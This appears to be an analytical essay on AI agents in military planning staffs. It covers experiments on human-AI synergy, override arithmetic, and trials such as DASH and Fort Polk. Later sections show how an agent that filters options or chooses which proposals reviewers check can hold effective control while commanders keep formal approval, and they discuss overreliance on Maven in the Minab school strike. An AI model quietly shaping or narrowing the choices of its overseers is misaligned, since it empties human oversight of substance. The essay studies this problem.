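An agent can influence a discussion without proposing a plan. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) uses "spillover" for effects of AI that carry over into conversations between people. In one experiment, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. Hidden instructions made the chatbot warm and sympathetic for some of them and formal for others. Each person then discussed the task face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

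People who have done the same task share some vocabulary anyway, so the researchers compared each remark with the words the speaker's own chatbot had used and with the words the other version of the chatbot had used with somebody else. On average, a remark contained 3.00 words from the speaker's own chatbot and 2.79 from the other. The difference, about one extra word in every five remarks, is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

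Riedl and colleagues also put 20 teams of three or four people on video calls to solve a puzzle in 40 minutes, while a voice assistant interrupted with recorded messages. Some teams heard useful hints and others heard useless or misleading ones, in either a human or a robotic voice. Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned and adopted its terms. When the messages were useless, teams ignored its terms for the central parts of the puzzle but still adopted those for minor parts. They did this although most participants did not trust the assistant and 77% did not regard it as a team member.

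The useless assistant's voice seemed to affect how well team members got on. Teams that heard a robotic voice used the pronouns that researchers associate with close groups, perhaps because they could unite against an obvious machine. Teams that heard a human voice rarely said "we", and their shared mental models (their understanding of the task and of one another's roles) were less aligned. With only five teams for each version, this pattern could easily be due to chance. The assistant was also just a set of recordings, which is a poor approximation of an AI agent.

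The words a staff picks up from an AI agent matter when they carry assumptions. If the agent's screen labels the northern site "primary" and the southern one "alternate", officers who adopt those labels will tend to discuss the south as a fallback. The agent's effect on attention may be more serious, because discussing the topics it raises leaves officers less time to bring up problems it has not mentioned.

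*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reported what happened as the share of AI agents in a group rose. In each game, 24 players described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. Players had a new random partner each round and earned more when their two descriptions were similar. The researchers measured how similar all the players' descriptions were at the end.

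| Agents among the 24 players | Final similarity compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|
| 3 (12.5%) | 8.0% higher |
| 8 (33.3%) | 23.1% lower |
| 12 (50%) | 14.5% lower |
| 18 (75%) | About 4% higher |

Chen and colleagues explain the dip as a contest between two ways of describing the shape. When there were three agents, they tended to adapt to the people. With eight or twelve, neither side fully adapted to the other, and with eighteen, the people moved towards the agents' descriptions. The group with three agents settled on something like a sitting rabbit, and the group with eighteen settled on triangles and squares. People in the group with eighteen were less happy with the description they ended up using. The agents had an advantage because they all ran on the same model. They began with similar descriptions and changed them less from round to round.

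The head counts in the study's supplement imply that only one group was tested at each proportion of agents, so the dip and recovery could reflect the particular people who took part. The game also has no right answer, so similarity does not measure accuracy. The finding that agents built on one model can behave as a bloc is more dependable. If the intelligence, operations and logistics sections each consult their own copy of a model, a headquarters may have such a bloc without anyone planning it.

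### What a group loses when everyone follows the agent

Suppose five officers each judge whether the northern site is better, and each is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that they are independent, so that one officer's mistake does not make another's more likely. A majority vote is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

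The 10 is the number of possible sets of three correct officers, and the 5 is the number of possible sets of four. The group is therefore right 83.7% of the time, much more often than any single member.

If five officers judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. Any one officer would gain ten percentage points by copying an AI agent that is right 80% of the time. But if all five copy it, the vote only repeats the agent's answer, and the group's accuracy falls by nearly four points to 80%.

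The loss does not grow steadily with the number of officers who copy the agent. The figures below assume that the others stay independent of the agent and of one another.

| Officers who copy the agent | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| One | 86.3% |
| Two | 84.7% |
| Three or more | 80.0% |

One officer who copies the agent acts as a better-informed member. Copying does harm once a third officer does it, because three of the five are a majority and the others cannot outvote the agent when it is wrong. The group does better still if all five officers judge for themselves and let the agent decide only when they split three to two. The group is then right 88.1% of the time, provided the agent's mistakes are independent of the officers' mistakes.

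The result depends on these numbers. An agent that is right more than 83.7% of the time is more accurate than the officers' majority vote, and agents may well be that accurate on some tasks. Officers who trained at the same schools and read the same map also share some of their mistakes, which reduces the benefit of voting, and a colonel is free to ignore the majority.

Judging independently does not solve the hidden profile problem either. Even if the three officers at the river judged separately and honestly, all three would vote for the wrong site. Separate judgment protects a group from copying one error, but members must share facts to bring out what each of them knows. A staff needs both, and the separate judgments have to come first because officers cannot easily return to an independent view after hearing everyone else's.

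*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that when groups of language models replayed discussions that people had held, the models ended up agreeing more than the people had. This is a reason for caution if a headquarters tries to get more disagreement by having several agents debate a plan among themselves. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, since the researchers made every model state a final view but used earlier answers for some of the people.

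### Dissent from a machine

Human groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that people argue weakly for points they do not believe, and that constant opposition strains relations with colleagues. An AI system has no such relations to protect. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues gave a language model this role in groups making risk predictions. According to the 2026 review, the model could improve decisions under the right conditions by leading groups to examine the information more carefully.

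Rank makes dissent harder, and one civilian experiment created a power imbalance fairly similar to that in a military staff. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could award the junior a bonus, and the instructions steered juniors towards a bolder option than the seniors preferred. Each group made one decision unaided and one with a system running GPT-4o. In one version, the system posted a gentle counterargument every eight messages. In the other, the junior could also write to it privately, and it would present the junior's point as its own.

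Counterarguments without the private channel made the atmosphere more flexible and juniors more satisfied. With the private channel, juniors contributed more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Across the experiment, the group's decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The tasks had no correct answer, so Lee and colleagues could not test whether either approach improved decisions. In interviews reported in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior was relieved that "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion", while another doubted that the extra effort was worthwhile if the outcome stayed the same.

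A private channel would also suit the brigade badly because everyone would guess that the point about the culvert came from logistics, the only section that opens the spreadsheet listing it. The colonel needs to know the source too, because it is a reason to believe the point.

An AI dissenter's manner matters too. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, placed 905 people in groups of three for ten-minute text discussions, without telling them that some of their partners were AI. Some AI partners had a supportive persona and others a contrarian one. Participants identified only 30.8% of the AI partners and mistook 27.6% of the human ones for AI, which is barely better than guessing.

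In groups of two people and one AI, a contrarian AI lowered people's sense that it was safe to speak by about 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups. Independent raters also scored the discussions lower. A supportive AI raised the quality of discussion without changing how safe people felt. Yet in a task ranking items for surviving in the cold, members of groups with one contrarian AI improved their own answers more than members of all-human groups did.

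Yan and colleagues studied AI partners disguised as people, whereas a staff would know that an objection came from software and might take it less personally. The contrarian AI also used more negative and moralising language than people did. Lee's system asked polite questions, which may be why it improved the atmosphere. An officer setting up an AI critic would do well to have it ask, without scolding, what could go wrong.

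Even a polite AI critic has no information about the culvert. It can prompt the staff to consider what would make the northern site a mistake, which gives the logistics officer a chance to mention the culvert, but the officer still has to speak up.

### Managing the discussion or recommending an answer

An agent can recommend a crossing site well only if its data include the drone report, the state of the bank and the culvert. An agent that manages the discussion needs only the conversation, which is a practical advantage when a brigade's crucial facts are in a radio call and a spreadsheet. But this facilitator cannot check a fuel calculation, and it will not know that the brigade could wait for bridging equipment unless somebody says so. A recommending agent can check the calculation and identify the option to wait, and it may find a better plan than the officers would.

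Officers can question a recommendation because it is a claim about which site is better. A facilitator's influence is harder to see because it comes from whom the software calls on and what it puts in the summary. If the software lists the drone report as "unconfirmed" and moves on, the group may move on too, much as the teams Riedl studied followed the topics of an assistant they did not trust. The two roles also overlap. The devil's advocate messages in Córdova's experiment proposed an alternative candidate, which is close to making a recommendation.

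A staff could use both, and the order probably matters. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think a problem through before they put it to the machine, and the voting figures support this. None of these experiments had a commander who hears the staff and then decides alone, so applying the results to a brigade takes some inference. Time need not be an obstacle, since Alsobay's groups talked for ten minutes and the colonel has 40 minutes.

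Each officer could write down a preferred site and the main fact against it before seeing the agent's recommendation. A human or AI facilitator could then ask each officer what they know about the northern site that is not in the system. Alsobay's groups often shared the relevant facts and still chose the wrong city, so someone also has to weigh the facts together. The operations officer could enter all three facts, tell the planning agent to list every option it had considered, and run the comparison again.

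## When a mixed team does better than its best member

If the brigade's officers pool their three facts and rerun the comparison, they will probably choose better than they would have without the agent. But the agent might have chosen just as well without the officers if somebody had typed in the three facts. To find out what its people add, a headquarters has to compare the mixed team with the agent alone as well as with the officers alone.

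Researchers use the term "human augmentation" for a mixed team's improvement over people working alone. Synergy is the amount by which the team outperforms the better of its human and machine members working alone. In an invented example, officers alone pick the right crossing site 70% of the time, an agent alone 80%, and the officers with the agent 76%. The agent improves the officers' accuracy by six percentage points, but synergy is minus four points because the team does worse than the agent alone.

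*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) uses "synergy" differently. It compares the team only with humans working alone, so even when the synergy figure is positive, the machine might have done better by itself. Other researchers say a pair shows complementarity when it does better than either member alone.

### What an override is worth

Suppose an agent recommends one of two options, such as north or south, and is right with probability *p*. An officer reviews each recommendation and sometimes overturns it. Because there are only two options, overturning a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer, and overturning a right one the wrong answer.

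Let *h* be the share of the agent's errors that the officer overturns, and *f* the share of its correct advice that the officer overturns. The agent is wrong in a fraction 1 − *p* of all decisions, and the officer rescues (1 − *p*)*h* of them. It is right in a fraction *p*, and the officer spoils *pf*. So:

gain over the machine alone = (1 − *p*)*h* − *pf*

An officer who catches half of the agent's errors and overturns only a tenth of its correct advice sounds like a good reviewer. Over 100 decisions, that officer has these effects:

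| Agent alone is right | Errors the officer corrects | Correct advice the officer spoils | Officer and agent together are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 7 | 78 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 90 | 5 | 9 | 86 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 88 |

The officer's review raises accuracy by two percentage points when the agent is right 80% of the time and lowers it by seven when the agent is right 95% of the time. The officer reviews no worse in the second case, but a better agent makes fewer errors for the officer to catch and gives more correct advice that the officer can wrongly overrule. The review breaks even at *p* = *h*/(*h* + *f*), which for this officer is about 83%.

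A headquarters could easily miss the point at which the officer stops helping, because the pair's results keep improving with every upgrade of the agent, from 78 right to 88. To improve on an agent that is right 95% of the time, an officer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn an error as to overturn correct advice. An officer who catches half of the errors must therefore overturn fewer than one in 38 correct recommendations.

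A mixed team can't do better than its best member if the officer overrules the agent on every disagreement, because the final answer is then always the officer's. If the officer is right 70% of the time and the agent 80%, the pair is right 70% of the time. The officer has to know when to overrule the agent. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, cite a proof that synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining two judgments depends only on how accurate each party is overall.

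The best reason to overturn a recommendation is usually a fact the agent lacked. Psychologists call such situations "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema without accounting for the leg he has just broken. On the invented scores, the northern site still leads when the collapsed culvert at the river is the only private fact added, even though the culvert looks like a broken-leg case. A logistics officer who overturned the recommendation because of the culvert alone would therefore be right only by luck.

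Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a wargame at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, where an AI system judged the result of each move. The students met both kinds of case. When they entered every friendly action in detail, the system's results consistently favoured their own side, and they often had to correct them. Later, when three friendly companies attacked more than five enemy companies, the system estimated that the friendly force kept 75% of its strength and the enemy 40%. The students thought this was far too optimistic.

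Before changing anything, the students asked how the system had reached the result. It had counted air support and artillery as fully effective, in line with the Army's tables, whereas the students had assumed without noticing that the support would achieve little. When they reran the move with weak support, friendly strength fell to 55%. Overturning the first result would therefore have discarded an answer that was correct by those tables, though nobody knows how a real battle would have gone.

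The formula treats *h* as fixed, but people may catch fewer errors as the machine improves. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which the algorithm's strong advantage makes people less likely to correct it. They also found that synergy is still possible despite automation bias if the people and the AI tend to make different mistakes. By this measure, an officer who never overrules the agent has no effect on performance, because the pair does exactly as well as the agent alone.

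An agent can help officers decide when to disagree with it by being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people worked with AI systems that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often a person and an AI together beat either one alone. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, each 0.1 increase in separation went with a gain of about two percentage points over the better of the two working alone.

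Most military decisions have more than two options, so rejecting a bad plan helps only if the replacement is better. A team can also reach an answer that neither party proposed at the start. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes this possibility in its account of complementarity. If officers and an agent disagreed over the north and south sites and their discussion led them to a third, the formula would not capture the gain.

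### What civilian experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of the older evidence, is a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly on AI systems that predate today's generative models. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short of it when that was the AI, as the override formula predicts.

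*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites an example from that work in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. If people corrected half of the AI's errors, they must have changed about a quarter of its correct answers to wrong ones.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers, and it updates itself as new work appears. By 26 October 2026 it had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Only 171 results included a score for the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This gap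 is larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may not have grown.

About 93% of the variation between results reflects differences between the experiments rather than chance, so it would be rash to apply the average to a brigade staff. Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks, than where they did not. They warn that this comparison is exploratory, because experiments with a division of labour may differ in other ways. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

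How people consult an AI system may matter as well. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, people who worked interactively with an AI model scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher on average than people working alone. They gained even from a model that scored below the typical person, and even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. In a separate dataset, where the AI gave advice and people could not reply, they gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. The datasets may differ in other ways, but the contrast is a reason to let officers question a planning agent before they accept or reject its recommendation.

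The study also found that skill at solving problems alone was only moderately related to skill at working with AI. The best planner on a staff will probably also be among the best at working with an agent, but a chief of staff shouldn't assume so.

Most of this research covers single decisions, whereas a staff may use the same agent for months and change its habits as it does. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, propose a definition of complementarity that accounts for earlier exchanges. The paper is a proposal for research and does not test whether human-AI pairs do better over time.

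### What the armed forces have tested

Testing for synergy requires scores on comparable problems for people alone, the machine alone, and the two together. None of these seven military trials has published all three.

| Trial | What it compared | Who scored it | Published result for people and machine together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | The same staff without AI, then with it | Air Force | Yes |
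| DASH 2 | Crews with and without AI | Air Force | No separate accuracy score |
| DASH 3 | Officers and AI tools | Air Force | No |
| Staff college | 14 students, and two students with agents | Not named | Yes, as a percentage match with the human brief |
| Fort Polk | Nothing; one brigade used AI | The brigade's own officers | Planning times only |
| COA-GPT at Fort Irwin | No comparison published | Not stated | No |
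| The "36% faster" test | Teams with AI and control groups | An unnamed organisation | Yes, but only a summary |

DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, was a series of three US Air Force experiments in 2025. In DASH 1, American and Canadian personnel worked through a combat scenario in the usual way, then a similar one with AI tools. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, they made decisions seven times faster with AI and produced three times as many valid solutions. An Air Force colonel said that the machine's errors were "on par with human error". Because the same people used AI second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

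DASH 2 came closer to a test of synergy. It compared crews working alone with crews using tools that match weapons to targets, built by six companies and an Air Force team. In an official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software answered in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A crew could not read nearly that many, so its performance would depend heavily on how it picked among them. Henley gives no accuracy score for the crews with the tools.

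In DASH 3, US, Canadian and British operators and a range of AI tools drew up courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The best machine took under a minute, and 97% of its options were viable.

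The comparison is between the best of several tools and typical people, and the Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the operators under stress. Most of the operators knew air operations best, and one had only two years' training. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the winning company had reformatted all the material for its software. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

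These are good reasons to doubt that a trained staff in its own headquarters would normally score 48%. The machine's 97% still suggests that a well-prepared tool can produce workable options very reliably on problems of this kind. Operators came to trust the tools more during the experiment, but the Air Force published no score for the plans that operators and tools produced together.

The DASH 3 figures also show how hard it would be for a reviewer to improve on that machine. If an officer spotted all three bad plans in every hundred and replaced them with human ones, of which 48% are viable, the officer would add about one and a half good plans. If the officer also wrongly rejected three of the 97 good plans and replaced them in the same way, the gain would disappear. People could still contribute by choosing among the viable plans, since a tactically valid plan can still be a poor answer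 to what the commander wants. The experiment's published scores do not cover that choice.

At the Command and General Staff College, 14 students did a mission analysis by hand in about five hours. Two others built a set of AI agents and produced the same kind of brief in two hours. If everyone worked throughout, the first group used about 70 hours of officers' time and the second used four. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), by an instructor and a student at the college, rates the AI-assisted brief at 60% "equivalence" to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams.

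An equivalence score of 100% means an exact match with the human brief, so a better brief would lose marks for being different. The article does judge the agents' problem and mission statements clearer than the students'. It does not name the scorer or say whether the scorer knew which team had written each brief. There was only one team of each kind, and nobody scored the agents' work without the two students. The saving in labour is still large enough to be believable, at least for the written parts of a brief.

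The trial at Fort Polk, Louisiana, was closer to real conditions. A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI throughout a training rotation and wrote three complete orders in about 23 hours each. Three captains from its staff, writing for the Modern War Institute, say this was much faster than most brigades. In one case a plans officer talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, and half an hour later the staff had a draft order based on the transcript. The commander and planners devised the courses of action themselves, without asking the AI for any.

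The AI got unit names wrong, invented names for control measures (the lines and points on a map that coordinate units) and misjudged travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains report that section chiefs caught these errors. But they could list only the errors the staff found, so the share it caught is unknown. The trial also had no comparison brigade. It is useful mainly as an example of a division of labour in which officers supplied the idea and software did the clerical work of turning it into an order.

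COA-GPT has been studied for longer, but the evidence of synergy is no better. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) summarises an earlier test in the computer strategy game StarCraft II, in which COA-GPT beat systems trained by trial and error and came close to expert human players. The Army Research Laboratory published no performance figures with its account of the July 2026 trial at Fort Irwin, but plans to study how generative AI changes the work of planning staffs. In their own experiment, Doumanas and colleagues gave ten disguised historical battles to language models and to military officers, but they assessed the two separately, so the experiment cannot measure synergy either.

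The claim that AI makes planning 36% faster is the hardest to assess. Scale AI, which leads the Thunderforge project, uses the figure in its marketing. According to the digest *Media Monitor*, "a leading defense research organization" found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality. Control groups would make this a stronger design than most of the others. But neither *Media Monitor* nor Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* names the organisation, cites a report, or says how many teams took part or who judged their work. Neither states outright that the teams used Thunderforge. Scale AI's advertisement also overstates the result by promising to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36%, since mission analysis is only one step in planning. Until the research organisation publishes its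 report, the figure is best treated as a company's claim.

Scale AI's researchers have published much fuller results for machines working alone. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 AI models the documents for ten invented crises and asked each for a mission analysis. Experts wrote 1,257 items for scoring the analyses, each a requirement to meet or a mistake to avoid. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across 16 of the models, analyses included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that a planner had to infer. About six in ten failures were omissions.

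This pattern of errors suggests that the staff can help by looking for what the agent's brief leaves out, since an officer who only checks whether each sentence is true will miss most of what is wrong with it. But Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not include briefs written by people, who might leave out just as much under the same conditions. Four qualified planners who marked a sample of the models' work agreed with one another only moderately, so in mission analysis it is harder to say when the machine is "right" than the override formula assumes.

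### Measuring what the officers add

A headquarters could test synergy in an exercise by giving comparable problems to its staff alone, its agent alone, and the two together. Scorers could then judge the plans without knowing which of the three produced each one. To estimate *h* and *f*, the staff would also have to record every recommendation it overturned. Records from real operations are much less useful for this, because a brigade that crosses in the south never learns how the northern crossing would have gone, whereas a wargame can play out both.

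The results would also go out of date, because agents can change from one session to the next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that tests of agents do not justify broad claims about how they will behave in service. It recommends narrower claims, such as how an agent performs within a defined type of mission, with stated conditions under which the evidence expires. If the brigade found that its officers improved on its agent, it would have to test again after getting a new model. A more accurate model would make it harder for the same officers to add anything.

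## Who decides in name and who decides in effect

A brigade's planning agent might improve until the brigade's officers rarely find a good reason to overrule it. The colonel would still approve every plan and sign every order, and nobody else would have the right to do so, but it is less clear whether the colonel would still decide anything. Economists had a way to answer that question long before planning agents existed.

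### The right to decide and control of the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide, and real or effective authority as actual control over what happens. People with formal authority often have limited real authority. In the paper's examples, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board and often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose, and a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

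Their explanation is that the person with the right to decide often knows less than their adviser. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects, some so bad that neither would choose without information. The superior has probability *E* of learning how good each project is, and the subordinate has probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate suggests. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts the suggestion because choosing by herself risks a worse result. If neither is informed, no project is chosen. The subordinate therefore decides in effect with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

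In an invented example, a colonel understands 60% of decisions well enough to judge them unaided, and the staff understands 50%. The headquarters then brings in an agent that is informed on 95% of decisions, and so many more proposals arrive that the colonel can properly study only 20% of them.

| What happens | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The colonel decides from personal knowledge: *E* | 0.60 | 0.20 |
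| The colonel accepts the advice: (1 − *E*)*e* | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Neither knows enough: (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The adviser's share would have risen from 0.20 to 0.38 if only the adviser had improved, and to 0.40 if only the colonel had become busier. The two changes together nearly quadruple it, although the colonel's formal authority is unchanged.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior puts less effort into informing herself as her subordinate becomes better informed, because she has less to gain by it. Overload and urgency also shift control to subordinates. For example, company directors who first look at the annual report when they have to approve it usually have no choice but to accept it.

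A commander can still gain from losing control in this way. In Aghion and Tirole's model, α is how much the subordinate's favourite project is worth to the superior, as a share of what her own favourite is worth. Leaving aside the effort of investigating, her expected result is *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α, where 1 means that she always gets the project she wants most. The changes in the table raise the colonel's result from 0.78 to 0.88 if α is 0.9, but lower it from 0.72 to 0.66 if α is 0.6. The break-even value of α is about 0.71.

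A colonel therefore does better to decide less when the agent plans much as the colonel would wish. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate may prefer a project because it helps his career or saves him work. An AI agent has no such motives, but it can still plan for the wrong thing, for instance by favouring the fastest route because speed is easy to score. The Army Research Laboratory's difficulty in conveying a commander's intent to COA-GPT is a difficulty in raising α, the degree to which the agent's plans match the commander's wishes.

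### What an approval controls

When the Pentagon announced Agent Network, it said commanders remain in charge of every decision. The reasoning behind such assurances is that the software only recommends and a human approves or rejects each recommendation, so authority stays where it was.

A person who approves an AI agent's recommendations has formal authority over the decision, but has effective authority only if they know enough to reject a bad recommendation. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior approves every proposal, so the subordinate decides in effect.

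A right of approval has some value even when its holder is uninformed. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that their result changes if one of the plausible projects would do the superior real harm. The superior can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful one. A colonel who knows nothing about riverbanks can likewise refuse to sign until somebody shows that the northern exit will bear tanks, but only if the colonel knows to ask about that danger.

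The option to wait a day for bridging equipment is harder to recover, because the agent dropped it before anyone saw it. The colonel could reject the agent's 85% recommendation and cross in the south, and would look firmly in charge, but could not choose to wait. In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, the subordinate chooses which projects to tell the superior about.

Whoever writes the list of options can control the decision without overruling the colonel. Suppose the colonel would rank waiting first, south second and north third, and always chooses the best option on the list. If the list includes all three, the colonel waits. If it includes only north and south, the colonel chooses south. If it includes north and two hopeless plans, the colonel chooses north.

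One reply is that human staffs have always filtered options for commanders. Planners discard most of their ideas long before the commander sees a briefing, and an operations officer with a favourite plan can surround it with weak ones. A commander who heard every discarded idea would have no time left to command. If filtering takes authority away from commanders, it has done so since staffs took on this work about two centuries ago.

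This reply is right that commanders didn't have full control before AI, but that doesn't make all filters equally good. After a few months, a colonel knows that the operations officer hates waiting, and can ask the engineer for a separate view. An officer whose idea lost can also raise it again informally. If one agent filters for every section, nobody with a rival view has seen the unfiltered material, and other headquarters using the same model may be losing the same kinds of option.

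An agent can keep a complete list of the options it dropped, which human planners seldom do, so its filtering could be easier to inspect than theirs. At the river, showing what the agent had dropped would have required only a third line on the screen.

### Six minutes each

A hypothetical targeting cell receives 600 proposals from an agent in 12 hours and has five people to review them. Between them they have 5 × 12 × 60 = 3,600 minutes, or six minutes for each proposal. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, because the reviewer must find recent images, compare them with older ones and telephone whoever keeps the record, the cell can properly check 180 proposals, or 30% of the total.

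The other 420 go through unchecked, unless the cell spends only six minutes on each item or delays the operation. Checking all 600 properly would take 200 hours and require 17 reviewers.

If reviewers are informed only about proposals they have properly checked, *E* cannot exceed 0.3. At that limit, with an agent that is informed 95% of the time, (1 − *E*)*e* is 0.665, so about two thirds of the proposals go ahead on the agent's judgment. If the agent doubles its output and the cell stays the same size, the figure rises to about 0.81, even though every reviewer still has the right to refuse.

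The cell also has to choose which 180 proposals to check. Reviewers could start with those the agent marks as doubtful, which is efficient if the agent is good at identifying its own weak proposals. But then the agent largely decides which of its proposals people examine. A random sample avoids this but finds fewer mistakes. If 12 of the 600 proposals are bad, a random sample of 180 will contain an average of 3.6 of them.

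The 20-minute figure matters a great deal in this example. A radar station in open desert, filmed by a drone yesterday, may need only one minute, while a building in a town may need an hour. A cell with mostly easy targets could manage well with an average of six minutes, provided it can recognise the hard ones.

### What is known about the campaign against Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, tested this kind of arrangement at scale. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, which works out to about 340 a day.

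US officials have confirmed that AI did much of the preparatory work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that the Maven Smart System identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action for it. Klare reports that these covered the direction of attack and the munitions. Maven was therefore helping to draw up the options as well as finding targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a sworn declaration that the same Pentagon office made in June for a lawsuit against xAI. In it, the office credited a government version of xAI's Grok chatbot with contributing to Maven workflows that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, or one target about every three minutes.

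Official claims about speed are harder to interpret. In *Written Statement for the Record*, submitted to a House subcommittee in May, Stanley (2026) wrote that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours". These are presumably two different measures, and neither gives the time a person spent looking at a target.

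Just Security also cites reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could have processed before Maven. That pace does not prove that the checks were inadequate. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 targets take about 333 hours to check, which 14 reviewers on duty at all times could do in a day. Planners had also probably prepared many of the targets before the war. None of these accounts gives the number of reviewers or the time they took, which would show whether the checks were adequate.

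The worst known error was the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 180, most of them children. Evidence about the cause has emerged gradually, and much of it comes from unnamed officials.

The reports agree most closely that the United States was responsible and that its information about the site was out of date. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that an internal military investigation pointed to the same conclusions, and that officials thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view. Semafor added that anyone checking the target against old records would have been unlikely to suspect a mistake without comparing new satellite images with earlier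 ones.

Later reports explained why the information stayed out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the military's systems did not share data and the note was missed. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a more serious allegation from CNN's sources that senior officials bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

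In September Bloomberg published an account from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. A partisan newsletter summarised the story in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline goes further than the text, which lists three failures: outdated intelligence, deep cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and overreliance on Maven under time pressure. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. Some of the command's personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't.

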